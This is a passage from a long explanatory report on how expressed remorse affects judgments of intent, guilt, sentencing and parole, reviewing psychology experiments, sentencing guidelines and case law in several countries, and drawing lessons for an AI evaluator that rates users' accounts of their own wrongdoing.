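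*Judging the guilt of the un-guilty*, by Wahlers, Hart and Lambert (2024), suggests that people who cause harm by accident make a better impression by expressing concern for the victim than by blaming themselves. In the third experiment, 653 participants judged someone who had accidentally harmed another person. The experiment varied whether that someone expressed self-blame and whether they expressed concern for the person harmed. Concern improved ratings of their character and likability at least seven times as much as self-blame did. So a driver who says "I keep thinking about her parents" should make a better impression than one who says "It's all my fault", although neither sentence helps to establish whether he was speeding.

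The over-scrupulous narrator feels terrible about nearly everything. Such a person might still sleep badly over reaching the hospital ten minutes late, even though an ambulance was blocking the road. If they would voice remorse after 95% of real wrongs and 90% of imaginary ones, their remorse raises a 50% probability of wrongdoing only to 51%. An evaluator rarely knows how readily a stranger feels guilty, but it can notice when the guilt is out of proportion to the event. Anderson's observers seem to have done something similar, since they didn't think better of people who felt extreme and inappropriate guilt, such as guilt over an accident they had no part in causing.

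An evaluator could make a more dangerous mistake with a victim of abuse who blames herself. Suppose a woman writes that she came home late without texting, that her partner threw her phone at the wall, and that she feels awful for provoking him. An evaluator that mechanically applied the earlier arithmetic would become more confident that she was at fault. She is the best witness to what happened that evening, but she may misjudge who was to blame. If her partner has spent years telling her that his temper is her fault, her remorse may reflect his opinion more than anything she did.

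The list of beliefs in *'Drugs That Make You Feel Bad'* helps explain the difference. The first two, that I did this and that it affected someone, are factual, and narrators are usually well placed to know whether they are true. The other two, that I wronged someone and that I am blameworthy, are the moral judgments the user has asked the evaluator to make. Remorse is therefore most useful as an admission when it hints at a fact the narrator has left out, such as a promise to the friend in the hospital. When the narrator has already described everything that matters, as the woman with the broken phone may have done, her remorse adds only her own moral judgment, and the evaluator should form its own.

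Some narrators are sorry only about being caught. "I feel awful, because now none of our friends will speak to me" suggests that the narrator did something, but it doesn't support the idea that they meant well, because spiteful people dislike losing their friends as much as careless people do.

In *The Effects of Responses to Offending and Criminal History on Punishment*, an honours thesis from the University of Adelaide, Johnson (2019) asked members of the public about a man who had committed an assault. They generally judged him more harshly when he expressed regret, which can be entirely about one's own losses, than when he expressed remorse or shame.

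*Defendant Remorse, Need for Affect, and Juror Sentencing Decisions* (2012) tested whether a defendant's words and behaviour affect how remorseful he seems. In the study, 184 American students watched an actor play a convicted murderer, who either apologised for the death and the pain he had caused, or apologised only to his own family and regretted the opportunities he had missed. The choice of script made no significant difference to how remorseful he seemed, but his behaviour did. On a five-point scale, participants rated his remorse at 4.00 when he cried and hung his head, and at 3.34 when he looked bored, smiled and passed notes to his lawyer. An AI evaluator reading a typed story can't observe the narrator's behaviour, so it has only the words to judge by.

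### What people infer from a wrongdoer's remorse

People do infer a better motive from expressed remorse. In *The effects of post-transgression remorse on perceived aggression, attributions of intent*, by Tedeschi, Schwartz and colleagues (1978), participants read about two boys who used a rope to trip a little girl. One of the boys then expressed either remorse or pleasure, and the other said nothing. When the first boy expressed remorse, participants thought he had intended less harm and was less likely to do it again, and they punished him less.

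They also saw the silent boy as more aggressive when his companion was remorseful, although his own behaviour was the same. When an evaluator hears from only one party to a quarrel, that narrator's remorse might make the other person look worse, simply because the other person has had no chance to express any.

Children reason in much the same way. In *Children's reactions to transgressions*, by Darby and Schlenker (1989), second and fifth graders judged a child who had damaged another child's property and was later either remorseful or happy when talking about it. They thought the remorseful child had better motives, had done the damage unintentionally and was less to blame. But if the child had a bad reputation, they took the remorse as a sign of worry about punishment.

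In both experiments, however, remorse was compared with something worse than silence. If a boy enjoys hurting a little girl, his enjoyment is itself evidence of what he intended. The first study in *Remorse for discrimination* (Gvirtz, Kotzur and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It drew on a real case in which a student killed himself after his roommate secretly filmed him with another man. The 87 participants recommended a milder punishment when the roommate apologised remorsefully than when he denied that the death was his fault and called the victim fragile. None of these comparisons can show how much of the difference was due to remorse and how much to callousness.

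Experiments with a neutral version allow a fairer test. In two of those that van Doorn and Kunst reviewed, remorse did not significantly change the sentence that participants recommended. Kleinke and colleagues told 184 students about a rapist who expressed remorse, denied feeling any, or did neither. McKelvie gave 174 students similar versions of a sexual assault case. Both crimes were very serious, so the result may not apply to a broken promise.

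Remorse seems to affect expectations about future behavior more readily than it affects sentences. Gold and Weiner (2000), in *Remorse, confession, group identity, and expectancies about repeating a transgression*, ran three studies that varied a wrongdoer's remorse along with other features, such as how much harm they had done. Of the judgments measured, remorse most affected whether participants attributed the act to a lasting trait or a passing lapse. That judgment largely shaped whether they expected the person to do it again. Gold and Weiner concluded that a confession improves those expectations only if it includes remorse.

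Proeve and Howells also found that remorse affected people's expectations of an offender more than the punishment they recommended. They asked 123 Australian criminal justice students, most of whom already worked in related jobs, about a rapist who felt remorse, felt shame or showed no feelings. Johnson reports that both emotions made participants more optimistic about his rehabilitation and his risk of reoffending. According to van Doorn and Kunst, neither emotion changed the type or length of sentence they recommended. These findings don't show whether the optimism was justified.

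The inference from remorse to wrongdoing also appears in the laboratory. In an experiment by Jehle and colleagues, also described in van Doorn and Kunst's review, 188 students watched a defendant in a homicide case who was either remorseful or remorseless. Remorse made participants more likely to find him guilty when he gave no explanation of what had happened, but less likely when he denied the crime. This makes sense if they took remorse without an explanation as an admission, and remorse with a denial as a decent person's sympathy.

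Niedermeier, Horowitz and Kerr (2001), in *Exceptions to the Rule*, found that the effect also depends on circumstances that have little to do with the facts. Their mock jurors considered a defendant accused of distributing HIV-tainted blood. In the first experiment, they rated him guiltier when he was remorseful, but only if they were applying a fair law. In the second, remorse made a male medical director seem guiltier and a male junior doctor seem less guilty.

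In studies that measure the two separately, expressed remorse affects judgments of character more consistently than it affects punishment. In one study from *How bodily expressions of emotion after norm violation influence perceivers’ moral judgments*, observers credited people who showed shame or sadness with a stronger moral sense, but were no less inclined to punish them. Silver and Berryessa, whose experiment van Doorn and Kunst include, did find an effect on punishment. Their 352 American participants thought an assailant less immoral if he showed remorse, and recommended a shorter sentence partly for that reason.

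By contrast, in *Effective connectivity and criminal sentencing decisions*, every participant, layperson or legal expert, reduced the sentence for a remorseful murderer and increased it for a remorseless one. But each judged both kinds of defendant, which may have prompted them to treat the two differently.

Much of this research is weak. Van Doorn and Kunst rated the quality of the 32 experiments in their review from 0 to 5, and 27 scored 2 or less. In 23 of the experiments, the participants were university students. Studies using different methods agree that remorse improves impressions of the person, and this agreement is more convincing than any single result about sentencing.

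These findings concern intent, character, repetition, guilt, blame and punishment, but they don't directly show whether remorse makes the act itself seem less wrong. According to a review by Kupfer (2026), *Mental states*, people's judgments of wrongness depend largely on what they think was in the person's mind, while the outcome matters especially for blame and punishment. So if remorse persuades people that the harm was unintended, they may also judge the act less wrong. That reasoning would apply to the narrator who "never turned up", whose intention is unclear, but not to the narrator who went to a party and lied about the car. An evaluator that rated the second narrator's act as less wrong because of the remorse would therefore be making a mistake.

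## How criminal courts weigh remorse

Criminal courts mostly avoid treating remorse as evidence of lesser wrongdoing because they assess the wrongdoing first. The Sentencing Council's *Aggravating and mitigating factors in sentencing guidelines and their expanded explanations* (2024) describes the steps that courts in England and Wales follow. A court first decides how culpable the offender was and how much harm the offence caused, and those findings determine the starting point for the sentence. It considers remorse only at the second step, when it adjusts the sentence for aggravating and mitigating factors, and it applies any reduction for a guilty plea after that. So if a man who punched a stranger is deeply sorry, the court may give him a lighter sentence, but it doesn't revise its finding about how much harm the punch caused.

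In New South Wales, remorse and provocation appear in the same statutory list of mitigating factors. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Mitigating factors under s 21A(3)*, part of a handbook for judges, explains that provocation can make the offence itself less serious, while remorse concerns what the offender did afterwards and can reduce the penalty.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *How the Federal Sentencing Guidelines Work*, American federal judges calculate a numerical offence level by starting with a base level for the crime and adjusting it for the circumstances, the victim, the defendant's role and any obstruction of justice. They then consider whether the defendant has accepted responsibility. The order is much like the English one, but the reduction for accepting responsibility comes off the same number that measures how serious the crime was. Two robbers who did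 the same thing can finish at levels 28 and 25 because only the second accepted responsibility. Anyone who saw only the final numbers might think the second robbery was less serious. An AI evaluator that gives a story one overall score can cause the same confusion.

### What a court accepts as proof

Before reducing a sentence for remorse, an English court must be satisfied that the offender is genuinely remorseful for the offence, and "a simple assertion of the fact may be insufficient". Both points go back at least to the Sentencing Council's *M3 Remorse* (2019), and the Council kept them when it revised its explanation of this mitigating factor in 2024.

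The revision mostly concerned how offenders express remorse. The 2019 version warned that an offender's demeanour could mislead the court because of nerves, immaturity, a poor understanding of the system, an expectation of discrimination, or pressure from other people in the room. The Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments to sentencing guidelines* (2024) added to these reasons age, mental disorder, learning disabilities and communication difficulties, including those of people whose first language isn't English. It also extended the warning to the way offenders articulate their remorse, which is all an AI evaluator can assess.

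The Council had proposed adding "cultural differences" to the list, but dropped the phrase after several respondents called it vague. The Drive Partnership, drawing on its experience of domestic abuse, warned that abusers and the professionals who work with them often cite cultural differences to excuse abuse. The final text instead refers courts to the Equal Treatment Bench Book, a guide to treating different groups fairly.

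Some respondents made the more basic complaint that courts reduce sentences for remorse without any evidence of it. One individual wanted the Council either to remove the factor or to rename it "evidence of" remorse, so that courts would have to ask what the offender had done. This respondent argued that offenders who confess to the police or plead guilty already get credit for that, and that they only occasionally do anything more, such as giving first aid or mending the victim's fence. A group called Faster Fairer Justice said that offenders should have to earn the reduction, for instance by saving up compensation before the hearing. It pointed out that remorse could make the difference between prison and a community sentence.

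The researchers Ian Belton and Mandeep Dhami doubted that courts could do what the explanation requires. A judge has to decide whether a stranger is telling the truth without questioning them in detail, while remembering that the stranger's manner may mislead. They suggested that the Council should at least say how much a written apology to the victim should count.

The Sentencing Council replied that remorse will carry most weight when there is some evidence of its depth, but that a court may sometimes be right to take remorse into account without such evidence. It declined to abolish the factor, partly because it hadn't consulted on doing so and partly because a genuine expression of remorse may give victims some solace, which has no bearing on whether the offender deserves less blame.

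Before the consultation, the Sentencing Council had tested the factor on sentencers. Ten magistrates read about a man who was shocked when he saw CCTV footage of the assault he had committed, said he wasn't proud of it, and knew that he needed to change. Half of them counted this as remorse. One magistrate said "some may say that's remorse but I don't think it is". Magistrates applying the same explanation to the same words can therefore disagree about whether those words amount to remorse at all. Ten judges read a different case, about a drug dealer who expressed remorse through a representative, and most of them counted this as remorse. Because the cases differed, this doesn't show that judges are more generous.

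In New South Wales, remorse can mitigate a sentence under section 21A(3)(i) of the state's sentencing Act only if the offender has provided evidence that they have accepted responsibility for what they did. They must also have acknowledged the injury, loss or damage they caused, made reparation for it, or both.

Judges in New South Wales must also decide whether the remorse is genuine. In a 2011 case quoted in the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Subjective matters*, Justice Buddin defined remorse as regret for the wrongdoing, because any offender can be assumed to regret getting caught. Reparation counts only if the offender has made it by the time of sentencing, and even repaying stolen money doesn't necessarily prove remorse. By these standards, "I feel awful about it" is weak evidence of remorse. "I lied about the car, and my friend sat there for hours because of me" is much stronger evidence,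 although it doesn't mention the narrator's feelings.

The Act doesn't specify how an offender should provide evidence of remorse. Many offenders never testify at their sentencing hearing. Instead, they tell a psychologist or probation officer that they are sorry, and their lawyer gives the judge the report, so the prosecutor can't question them about it. In *Qutami* (2001), the state's Court of Criminal Appeal warned judges not to rely uncritically on such statements. Later judges took the warning further. Pace and El-Choufani's *Fact Finding on Sentence* quotes a 2017 judgment, *Imbornone*, which reviews the earlier cases and concludes that many untested statements deserve "little or no weight". In one of those cases, the court called it "a triumph of hope over experience" to believe sworn written statements that nothing else supported.

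The same court took a different view in *Lloyd* (2022). The offender had burst into a man's home with a box-cutter and four or five other people, apparently believing the man was a sexual predator. He didn't testify, but his lawyers relied on a psychologist's report that described a childhood of violence, abuse and abandonment. According to LSJ, a journal for lawyers in the state, the court observed that no principle makes untested statements automatically worth less. The Judicial Commission of NSW reports that the court went further and said such a principle would be wrong. The sentencing judge must assess how much weight a statement deserves in each case.

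Under *Lloyd*, a judge can still give little weight to an untested statement they find unconvincing, but can't dismiss it solely because the offender didn't testify. Pace and El-Choufani, who are defence lawyers, wrote before *Lloyd*, but their advice on making untested statements more persuasive fits the decision well. They suggest asking whether the offender made the statement for the hearing, whether anyone challenged it at the time, whether the offender has behaved consistently with it, and whether anything independent supports it. An apology blurted out in a police interview may therefore carry more weight than a polished one in a letter to the judge.

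### Guilty pleas and strong prosecution cases

A guilty plea avoids a trial, whatever the defendant's motive, and it may also be a sign of remorse. English courts treat any reduction for remorse as separate from the reduction for the plea. In New South Wales, the timing of the plea determines the size of the discount in serious cases, and the Judicial Commission of NSW's *Guilty pleas, disclosure and assistance* describes the time limits as inflexible. Appeal judges there have found errors where a judge gave part of the plea discount for remorse and where a judge mentioned remorse only when discussing the plea.

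New Zealand's Supreme Court drew the same distinction in *Hessell v R* (2010), a case about discounts for guilty pleas. It held that a guilty plea does not in itself show remorse. Judges should be sceptical of unsupported claims of remorse, which may be self-pity, but an offender who proves remorse should receive credit for it separately from the plea.

An article on the legal site Mondaq explains that judges in New South Wales generally ignore the strength of the prosecution's case when they set the discount for a guilty plea, because a plea saves the court a trial whether or not the prosecution would have won. They do consider it when they separately assess the offender's remorse, asking whether the plea was only what the Judicial Commission of NSW calls "a recognition of the inevitable".

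How strongly a guilty plea indicates remorse depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose that when the evidence is thin, 60% of remorseful offenders plead guilty and only 10% of unremorseful ones do. The ratio is 6, so a plea raises a 50% probability of remorse to 86%. Now suppose the police have clear CCTV footage, and 95% of remorseful offenders and 80% of unremorseful ones plead guilty. The ratio falls to about 1.2, and a plea raises the probability only from 50% to 54%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a plea is weak evidence of remorse when the offender had no realistic alternative.

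Courts in New South Wales make an exception when the case became strong only because the offender confessed and helped the police. A later guilty plea then keeps its value as evidence of remorse. Its value depends on how much the offender stood to lose when they first confessed. In the same way, a narrator who confessed to the friend before anyone suspected the lie would give better evidence of remorse than one who confessed after the friend saw photographs of the party.

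The American federal guidelines combine credit for remorse with credit for saving trial time, which these other systems try to keep separate. Under guideline 3E1.1, a defendant who "clearly demonstrates acceptance of responsibility" gets a reduction of two offence levels. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) also sets out a third level, which is still available. To receive it, a defendant must qualify for the first two and have an offence level of at least 16. The government must also ask the court to grant it, on the ground that the defendant gave notice of a guilty plea early enough to save the work of preparing for trial. The third level rewards saving time, and a completely unrepentant defendant could give the same early notice as a repentant one.

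A guilty plea doesn't entitle anyone to the first two levels. The commentary published by the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2011) says so, and adds that obstructing justice ordinarily indicates that a defendant has not accepted responsibility. It also asks appeal courts to give great deference to the sentencing judge, who is in a unique position to assess the defendant. In practice, however, the great majority of federal defendants receive the reduction. These figures from the U.S. Sentencing Commission cover the 2025 fiscal year:

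| Type of offence | Cases | No reduction | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences in prison | 377 | 1.9% | 92.3% | 5.8% |
| Tax | 404 | 5.0% | 8.9% | 86.1% |
| Robbery | 1,229 | 7.0% | 1.3% | 91.7% |
| Sexual abuse | 1,393 | 9.9% | 3.2% | 86.9% |
| Murder | 399 | 26.6% | 2.0% | 71.4% |

It is very unlikely that 93% of federal robbers felt remorse in Maslen's sense. Most federal defendants plead guilty, and whether they get the reduction depends largely on that plea. The lower rate for murder probably reflects how many of those defendants go to trial more than how sorry they are.

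Late remorse may not earn a reduction under this guideline, even if it is real. Casemine's *No § 3E1.1 Reduction for Post‑Sentencing Remorse After Trial* discusses a November 2025 decision about Stanford Coleman, who was sentenced for conspiring to distribute oxycodone and later won a new sentencing hearing. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that remorse he developed after his trial and first sentence did not earn the reduction, because acceptance of responsibility has to be timely. Judges can still consider rehabilitation among the broader factors that Congress requires them to weigh.

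The Commission recently considered a separate guideline, 3E1.2, for offenders who had begun to rehabilitate themselves after the offence, as Sentencing Matters' *The U.S. Sentencing Commission’s Proposed 2026 Guideline Amendments* describes. It would have allowed judges to credit what people did before sentencing, which is often better evidence of change than a plea. Law360's *Sentencing Commission Votes To Enact Modest Reform Agenda* reports that the Commission did not adopt it. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, lists the subjects of the seven amendments it did approve, and acceptance of responsibility is not among them.

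### When an offender shows no remorse

English courts must never treat a lack of remorse as an aggravating factor, and courts in New South Wales follow the same rule. This rule seems odd given the calculation in the previous section, where silence counted slightly against a narrator.

The explanation is that a court needs more proof to increase a sentence than to reduce it. In New South Wales, an offender has to show that a mitigating factor is more likely than not, while the prosecution has to prove an aggravating factor beyond reasonable doubt. If a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that an offender is remorseful, that is too low to reduce the sentence, and the 60% chance that the offender feels no remorse is far too low to increase it. The sentence therefore stays the same, even if the offender's silence influenced the judge's estimate. Pace and El-Choufani quote another judge, who said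 more generally that failing to persuade the court of a mitigating fact is not the same as persuading it of the opposite.

Another reason not to punish defendants for showing no remorse is that it would be unfair to those who deny the charge. In *Remorselessness*, an article on Canadian law, Ruggeberg describes the choice these defendants would face. They could maintain their innocence and risk a longer sentence, or express remorse during the trial and undermine their defence. If they waited until after the verdict, their remorse would look less genuine. Some also want to appeal, and they can hardly apologise for a crime they still deny.

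This reasoning still allows unequal sentences. In *Roff*, a 2017 case from New South Wales, the court accepted that a remorseful offender may get a shorter sentence than an equally guilty accomplice who has not shown remorse. But a court may not lengthen the accomplice's sentence for lack of remorse. The difference between rewarding remorse and punishing its absence depends on what counts as the normal sentence, which is clear when remorse is unusual. But when 93% of federal robbers receive a reduction for accepting responsibility, the reduced sentence is the normal one, and the other 7% might reasonably feel that the court has punished them for going to trial.

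Canada also treats remorse as mitigating and generally doesn't allow judges to increase a sentence for its absence, but its courts have recognised exceptions in unusual circumstances. One is for offenders whose lack of remorse shows they are likely to be dangerous in future. Canadian judges have cited a man who declared that he was a gangster and loved every minute of it. Another is for offenders who blame their victims. In *Hajar*, a man had lured a 14-year-old girl online and met her for sexual purposes. He told the professionals assessing him that her parents should have supervised her computer use, and suggested that she was "easy". Alberta's Court of Appeal held that the sentencing judge could treat these remarks as aggravating. They could not have been part of any defence, so taking them into account didn't punish him for defending himself.

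Ruggeberg argues that these exceptions should apply only when an offender has clearly shown a lack of remorse through words or actions. Failing to express remorse should not be enough, because the offender may be relying on the right to a fair trial, and judges can easily misread an offender's manner. The New Brunswick Court of Appeal has suggested a harsher rule for people who plead guilty, under which their silence would count against them unless it had a rational explanation. That was a passing remark, and Ruggeberg found no reported case that had applied it. Under his test, a narrator's statement that "I'd do it again" could count against them, but saying nothing about their feelings would not.

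Under a third Canadian exception, a judge may treat a lack of remorse as evidence of the offender's state of mind during the crime. Of the exceptions, this comes closest to using remorse to decide what the offender did. Catherine Fraser, then Alberta's chief justice, reasoned that a lack of remorse may show that the offender was indifferent to the victim's suffering all along, and that a hardened attitude deserves more blame than a temporary lapse of judgment. Ruggeberg's example is *Hill*, in which a man murdered a pregnant woman to stop her from telling people he was the father. He buried her in a shallow grave and told elaborate lies about it. The judge thought his later statement of regret showed no understanding of the suffering he had caused, and said the case met the test of "very unusual circumstances". An appeal court later overturned the decision on other grounds.

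Even here, the killing, the burial and the lies gave the judge plenty of direct evidence of cruelty. Those facts, like the hospital narrator's invented breakdown, left little for later feelings to add. The exception is also risky, because a person who acted on impulse may harden afterwards to avoid facing what they did. A judge who assumed they had always felt that way would misjudge the crime.

### How much remorse changes a sentence

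The most precise figures come from the American sentencing guidelines, which recommend shorter sentences for defendants who accept responsibility. At offence level 28, a three-level reduction lowers the recommended range for someone with little or no criminal record from 78 to 97 months in prison to 57 to 71 months, roughly a quarter less. Because the same reduction also rewards pleading guilty, it can't be used to measure the effect of remorse alone.

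Judges in New South Wales should not quantify a separate discount for remorse, and they have to weigh it along with everything else. Discounts for guilty pleas are much easier to measure. In *Alou*, a case described by Pace and El-Choufani, the judge started from 52 years. The offender had pleaded guilty early but then lost a long dispute about the facts, so the judge took off 15% instead of 25%. The sentence was 44 years, where the full discount would have produced 39. The published reasons in most cases offer no comparable way to work out how much remorse affected the sentence.

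New Zealand judges express sentence discounts as percentages, but a single percentage can cover several factors. In the Court of Appeal's *Vaa v Vaa* (2025), a man who had pleaded guilty to importing methamphetamine appealed against a sentence of 11 years and 3 months. The sentencing judge had started from 15 years and taken off 25%. The man argued that this was too little for his guilty plea, cultural background and remorse, but the court dismissed the appeal. The whole discount was three years and nine months, so any part of it given for remorse was smaller than that.

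The 2012 survey of England that Maslen cites found that remorse was the most common mitigating factor for most kinds of offence. This finding shows how often judges mentioned remorse, but not how much it changed their sentences. Remorse might appear in thousands of cases and take only a few weeks off each sentence. Some judges may also decide on a lenient sentence for other reasons, then mention remorse because it helps justify that sentence.

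The stakes are highest in American death penalty cases, where jurors who have convicted someone of murder may have to choose between life imprisonment and death. Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells (1998), in *But Was He Sorry?*, analysed interviews with jurors from such cases in South Carolina and found that those who believed the defendant was sorry tended to favour a life sentence. Sundby (1998), in *The Capital Jury and Absolution*, found in interviews with California jurors that those who had chosen death often pointed to the defendant's lack of remorse. If a defendant denied the killing at trial and apologised only after the conviction, jurors tended to doubt the apology, which is the trap that Ruggeberg describes.

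These interviews show that belief in remorse and life sentences are correlated, but they don't show how far one causes the other. Jurors gave their accounts after the trial, when those who had voted for death had a reason to remember the defendant as cold. A juror who hears about an especially cruel killing may also be both more inclined to vote for death and less inclined to believe that the killer is sorry, even if the killer's remorse makes no difference to the vote. Researchers can adjust for cruelty statistically, but only as well as they can measure it.

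Ordinary sentencing records have a similar problem. Offenders who convince a judge of their remorse are probably also more likely to have pleaded guilty early, compensated the victim and stayed out of trouble since. Any of these could reduce a sentence on its own, so a comparison that ignores them will overstate the effect of remorse.

Real cases leave the effect of remorse uncertain, but experiments can isolate it by giving people the same crime and changing only the remorse. The experiments in the previous section produced mixed results, and those that included a neutral version for comparison found no significant effect on recommended sentences. However, the participants' decisions sent nobody to prison, so they may not reflect how judges and jurors behave. Remorse probably does shorten some sentences, since judges are instructed to let it, but neither the experiments nor the real cases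 give a reliable estimate of how much.

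## Remorse as a sign of future conduct in parole decisions

A sentencing judge decides how much punishment a crime calls for, while a parole board decides years later whether it is safe to release the person. *The Perils of Parole Hearings* (Shammas, 2019) describes a Californian hearing at which a commissioner told a prisoner what the board wanted to know: "How are you going to do back in society?" Sentencing courts sometimes make predictions too, as those in New South Wales do when they link remorse to rehabilitation, but prediction is a parole board's main task. Remorse helps with that prediction only if remorseful people are less likely to reoffend.

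Most American states let parole boards consider a prisoner's remorse and insight, according to an opinion article in Gotham Gazette. The reasons for doing so matter especially in California, which holds a third of all American prisoners serving life sentences (Young and Chimowitz, 2022, *How parole boards judge remorse*). Two commissioners usually conduct each hearing there, and if they refuse parole, the prisoner waits between 3 and 15 years for the next one. Under state law, they should normally grant parole at the first hearing, but most hearings end in refusal. The governor can also reverse the board's decision to release a murderer.

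### Remorse and insight in Californian law

California's parole regulations count signs of remorse in a prisoner's favour. These include trying to repair the damage, getting help for the victim, and showing an understanding of "the nature and magnitude of the offense". The regulations don't set how much weight these signs should have, and the California Supreme Court took up that question in two cases it decided on the same day.

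The first was the California Supreme Court's *In re Lawrence* (2008). In 1971, Sandra Lawrence shot her lover's wife, Rubye Williams, and stabbed her with a potato peeler. She spent 11 years on the run before giving herself up, and at first she suggested that her lover might have committed the murder. In prison she took responsibility for it, went through years of therapy and earned a master's degree. From 1993 onwards, five psychologists concluded in 12 evaluations that she was no longer a significant danger. The board approved her release four times, and each time the sitting governor reversed the decision. The last reversal relied only on the gravity of the murder.

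The court ruled for Lawrence. It called a parole decision "essentially a prediction concerning the future" and held that the brutality of a crime can justify refusing parole only if it still helps to predict danger. The court found that Lawrence's crime no longer helped to predict danger, given the 36 years that had passed and everything she had done since.

The governor had also hinted that Lawrence wasn't sorry, pointing to her statement to the board that she saw Mrs Williams as an "obstacle" and a "problem". The court read the rest of her statement and found that she was describing how she had thought at 24, and condemning it. An AI evaluator could easily make the governor's mistake. A narrator who writes "I told myself she could get a taxi" may be making an excuse or admitting to having made one at the time.

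Under the ruling, boards may still treat a decades-old crime as evidence of danger if the prisoner lacks insight or remorse. The California Supreme Court's *In re Shaputis* is an example. Richard Shaputis killed his wife in 1987 with a single shot at close range, after years of beating her and his previous wife. He behaved impeccably in prison, and the court accepted that he felt some remorse. It still upheld the governor's refusal to release him, partly because he had no insight into his violence and kept calling the shooting an accident.

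Insight here means understanding why you did what you did. A person can feel deep remorse for a crime without knowing what led to it. In the hospital story, "I feel awful about it" expresses distress, while "I lie whenever I think someone will be angry with me" identifies a habit the narrator could work on. The second statement expresses no feeling, but it is more useful for predicting what the narrator will do next time.

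The court said that prisoners need "no special formula" to express insight or remorse. That protects people who are bad with words, but it gives the board little guidance. Three of the seven justices saw no basis for releasing Lawrence while keeping Shaputis in prison, and would have deferred to the governor in both cases. Governors soon used the new ground much more often. According to figures that Young and Chimowitz cite, lack of insight appeared in 12% of the governor's reversals before the Shaputis decision and in 78% the following year. A decline in prisoners' insight is unlikely to explain so large an increase in one year.

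The California Supreme Court considered Shaputis's case again in *In re Richard Shaputis* (2011). He had refused to speak to the board's psychologist or answer the board's questions about the murder. He relied instead on a report from a psychologist he had hired and a statement he had prepared with his lawyer. The statement expressed deep regret and blamed his own character but didn't discuss the murder. The court held that the board could reasonably find this evidence unconvincing.

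His lawyers also challenged the use of insight as a predictor, arguing that major studies had found no relationship between insight into past behaviour and future violence. The court declined to judge the research, saying that this was a job for legislators or for the board when it writes its rules. It added that ignoring a prisoner's understanding of the crime would be unreasonable. This is a weak answer to a claim about evidence, because a reasonable idea about who will reoffend could still be false, and the lawyers were citing studies that had tested this one.

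Justice Goodwin Liu agreed with the result but took the research more seriously. He accepted that a lack of remorse may indicate a psychopathic personality, which is associated with reoffending. But he found no support for the general claim that people reoffend more if they can't explain their crimes or won't admit the official version of them. He wanted the board to explain in each case why a particular gap in insight made the prisoner dangerous. Otherwise, he warned, lack of insight could become "a new talisman" for keeping almost every life prisoner locked up, since hardly anyone fully understands their own behaviour.

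Courts have sometimes enforced that requirement. Leslie Van Houten took part in the Manson murders of 1969 and later spent decades in therapy and self-help programmes. When the governor rejected her explanation of her part in the crimes, the California Court of Appeal called this "unsupported intuition" and ruled in her favour.

### What a prisoner has to do to seem remorseful

Young and Chimowitz wanted to know how commissioners recognise remorse, since they can't observe it directly. They drew on interviews with 25 commissioners, about a third of those then conducting parole hearings in California. Most interviews lasted one to two and a half hours.

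Commissioners expected a remorseful prisoner to confirm the official account of the crime in detail. One prisoner remembered firing a single shot, but the autopsy report recorded two bullets. The commissioner concluded that the prisoner couldn't face having shot his victim twice. Commissioners also treated changes in a prisoner's story over the years as a sign that he lacked remorse, although memories of a violent night 20 years ago are bound to shift. Another man had a degree, job offers and a thick binder of achievements, but the panel refused him parole after he would say only that he had made "a bad judgment" when asked about the brutal way he had suffocated his victim.

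A remorseful prisoner also had to attribute the crime to something in himself. He could mention drinking or a bad temper if he had dealt with it, but not poverty, a manipulative partner or a victim who sold drugs, even if his account was accurate. Commissioners expected him to have changed through prison programmes, and several were impatient with prisoners who said their prison didn't offer the right ones.

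The last requirement was to share the prison system's view of right and wrong. One former gang member showed the panel a large tattoo of a cross, which he had got in prison to cover his gang tattoos, as proof that he had left the gang. The commissioner called it "criminal thinking" because he had broken the rule against prison tattoos. Another prisoner proudly described talking someone out of a stabbing, but he had not reported it to the staff because he was "not a rat". The commissioner told the interviewer that this showed he was still a criminal.

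Some of these tests make sense as ways to predict future conduct. A man who still thinks his wife provoked him into shooting her may well be dangerous to a future wife. But the man who prevented a stabbing had done something most people would want a released prisoner to do. Young and Chimowitz conclude that commissioners use a prisoner's acceptance of the system's values as a substitute for the remorse they can't observe. A prisoner could accept those values without being sorry, or be deeply sorry and still think the prison's rules are foolish.

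The interviews show how commissioners describe their decisions, but people don't always know what persuades them. Statistical work by Young and Pearlman, which Young and Chimowitz cite, confirms at least that disciplinary citations significantly affect a prisoner's chances of release. Commissioners can check these citations in a file, unlike remorse.

### Whether remorse predicts reoffending

Young and Chimowitz point out that researchers have rarely tested whether remorse makes people less likely to reoffend. The closest evidence concerns guilt and shame. In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) measured how prone 476 people were to guilt, to shame and to blaming others shortly after they entered jail. A year after the participants' release, the researchers interviewed 332 of them about what they had done since, and they obtained official arrest records for 446.

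People who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year after release. People prone to shame were more likely to blame others, which in turn predicted more crime. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*, those who felt shame without blaming others were less likely to end up back in jail. Other studies that Young and Chimowitz mention also link guilt to less reoffending, but they either link shame to more reoffending or find no difference.

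This gives some support to parole boards, especially to their dislike of prisoners who blame other people. But guilt-proneness is a general tendency, and a person who readily feels guilty about forgotten birthdays may feel no guilt about a robbery they consider justified. The researchers also took their measurements near the start of a jail stay and followed people for one year after release, whereas a Californian life prisoner may face the board after 20 years in prison, and the board must consider the rest of that prisoner's life. Nearly a third of the original group missed the follow-up interview, and they may have been the ones doing worst, although the arrest records cover most of that gap.

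Above all, participants in the study had much less reason to pretend. A prisoner at a parole hearing knows that release may depend on expressing remorse, and any board that rewards such statements gives unremorseful prisoners a reason to make them. Stated remorse could therefore be almost useless for predicting reoffending, even if felt remorse is an excellent predictor. In an invented example, 200 guilty prisoners appear before a board, and half are truly remorseful. Of the remorseful prisoners, 10% would reoffend, compared with 30% of the others. If all 100 remorseful prisoners and 90 of the others express remorse, 37 of those 190 would reoffend. That is 19.5%, compared with 20% for the whole group.

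The psychologists Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon, who pooled 82 studies of sexual offenders in 2005, found that denying the crime and lacking empathy for victims each had little or no relationship with sexual or violent reoffending. Denial ought to be a clearer signal than stated remorse, because it usually counts against prisoners. One possible explanation for the finding is that people deny crimes for different reasons. A man may deny an offence because he sees nothing wrong with it, or because he is too ashamed to admit it.

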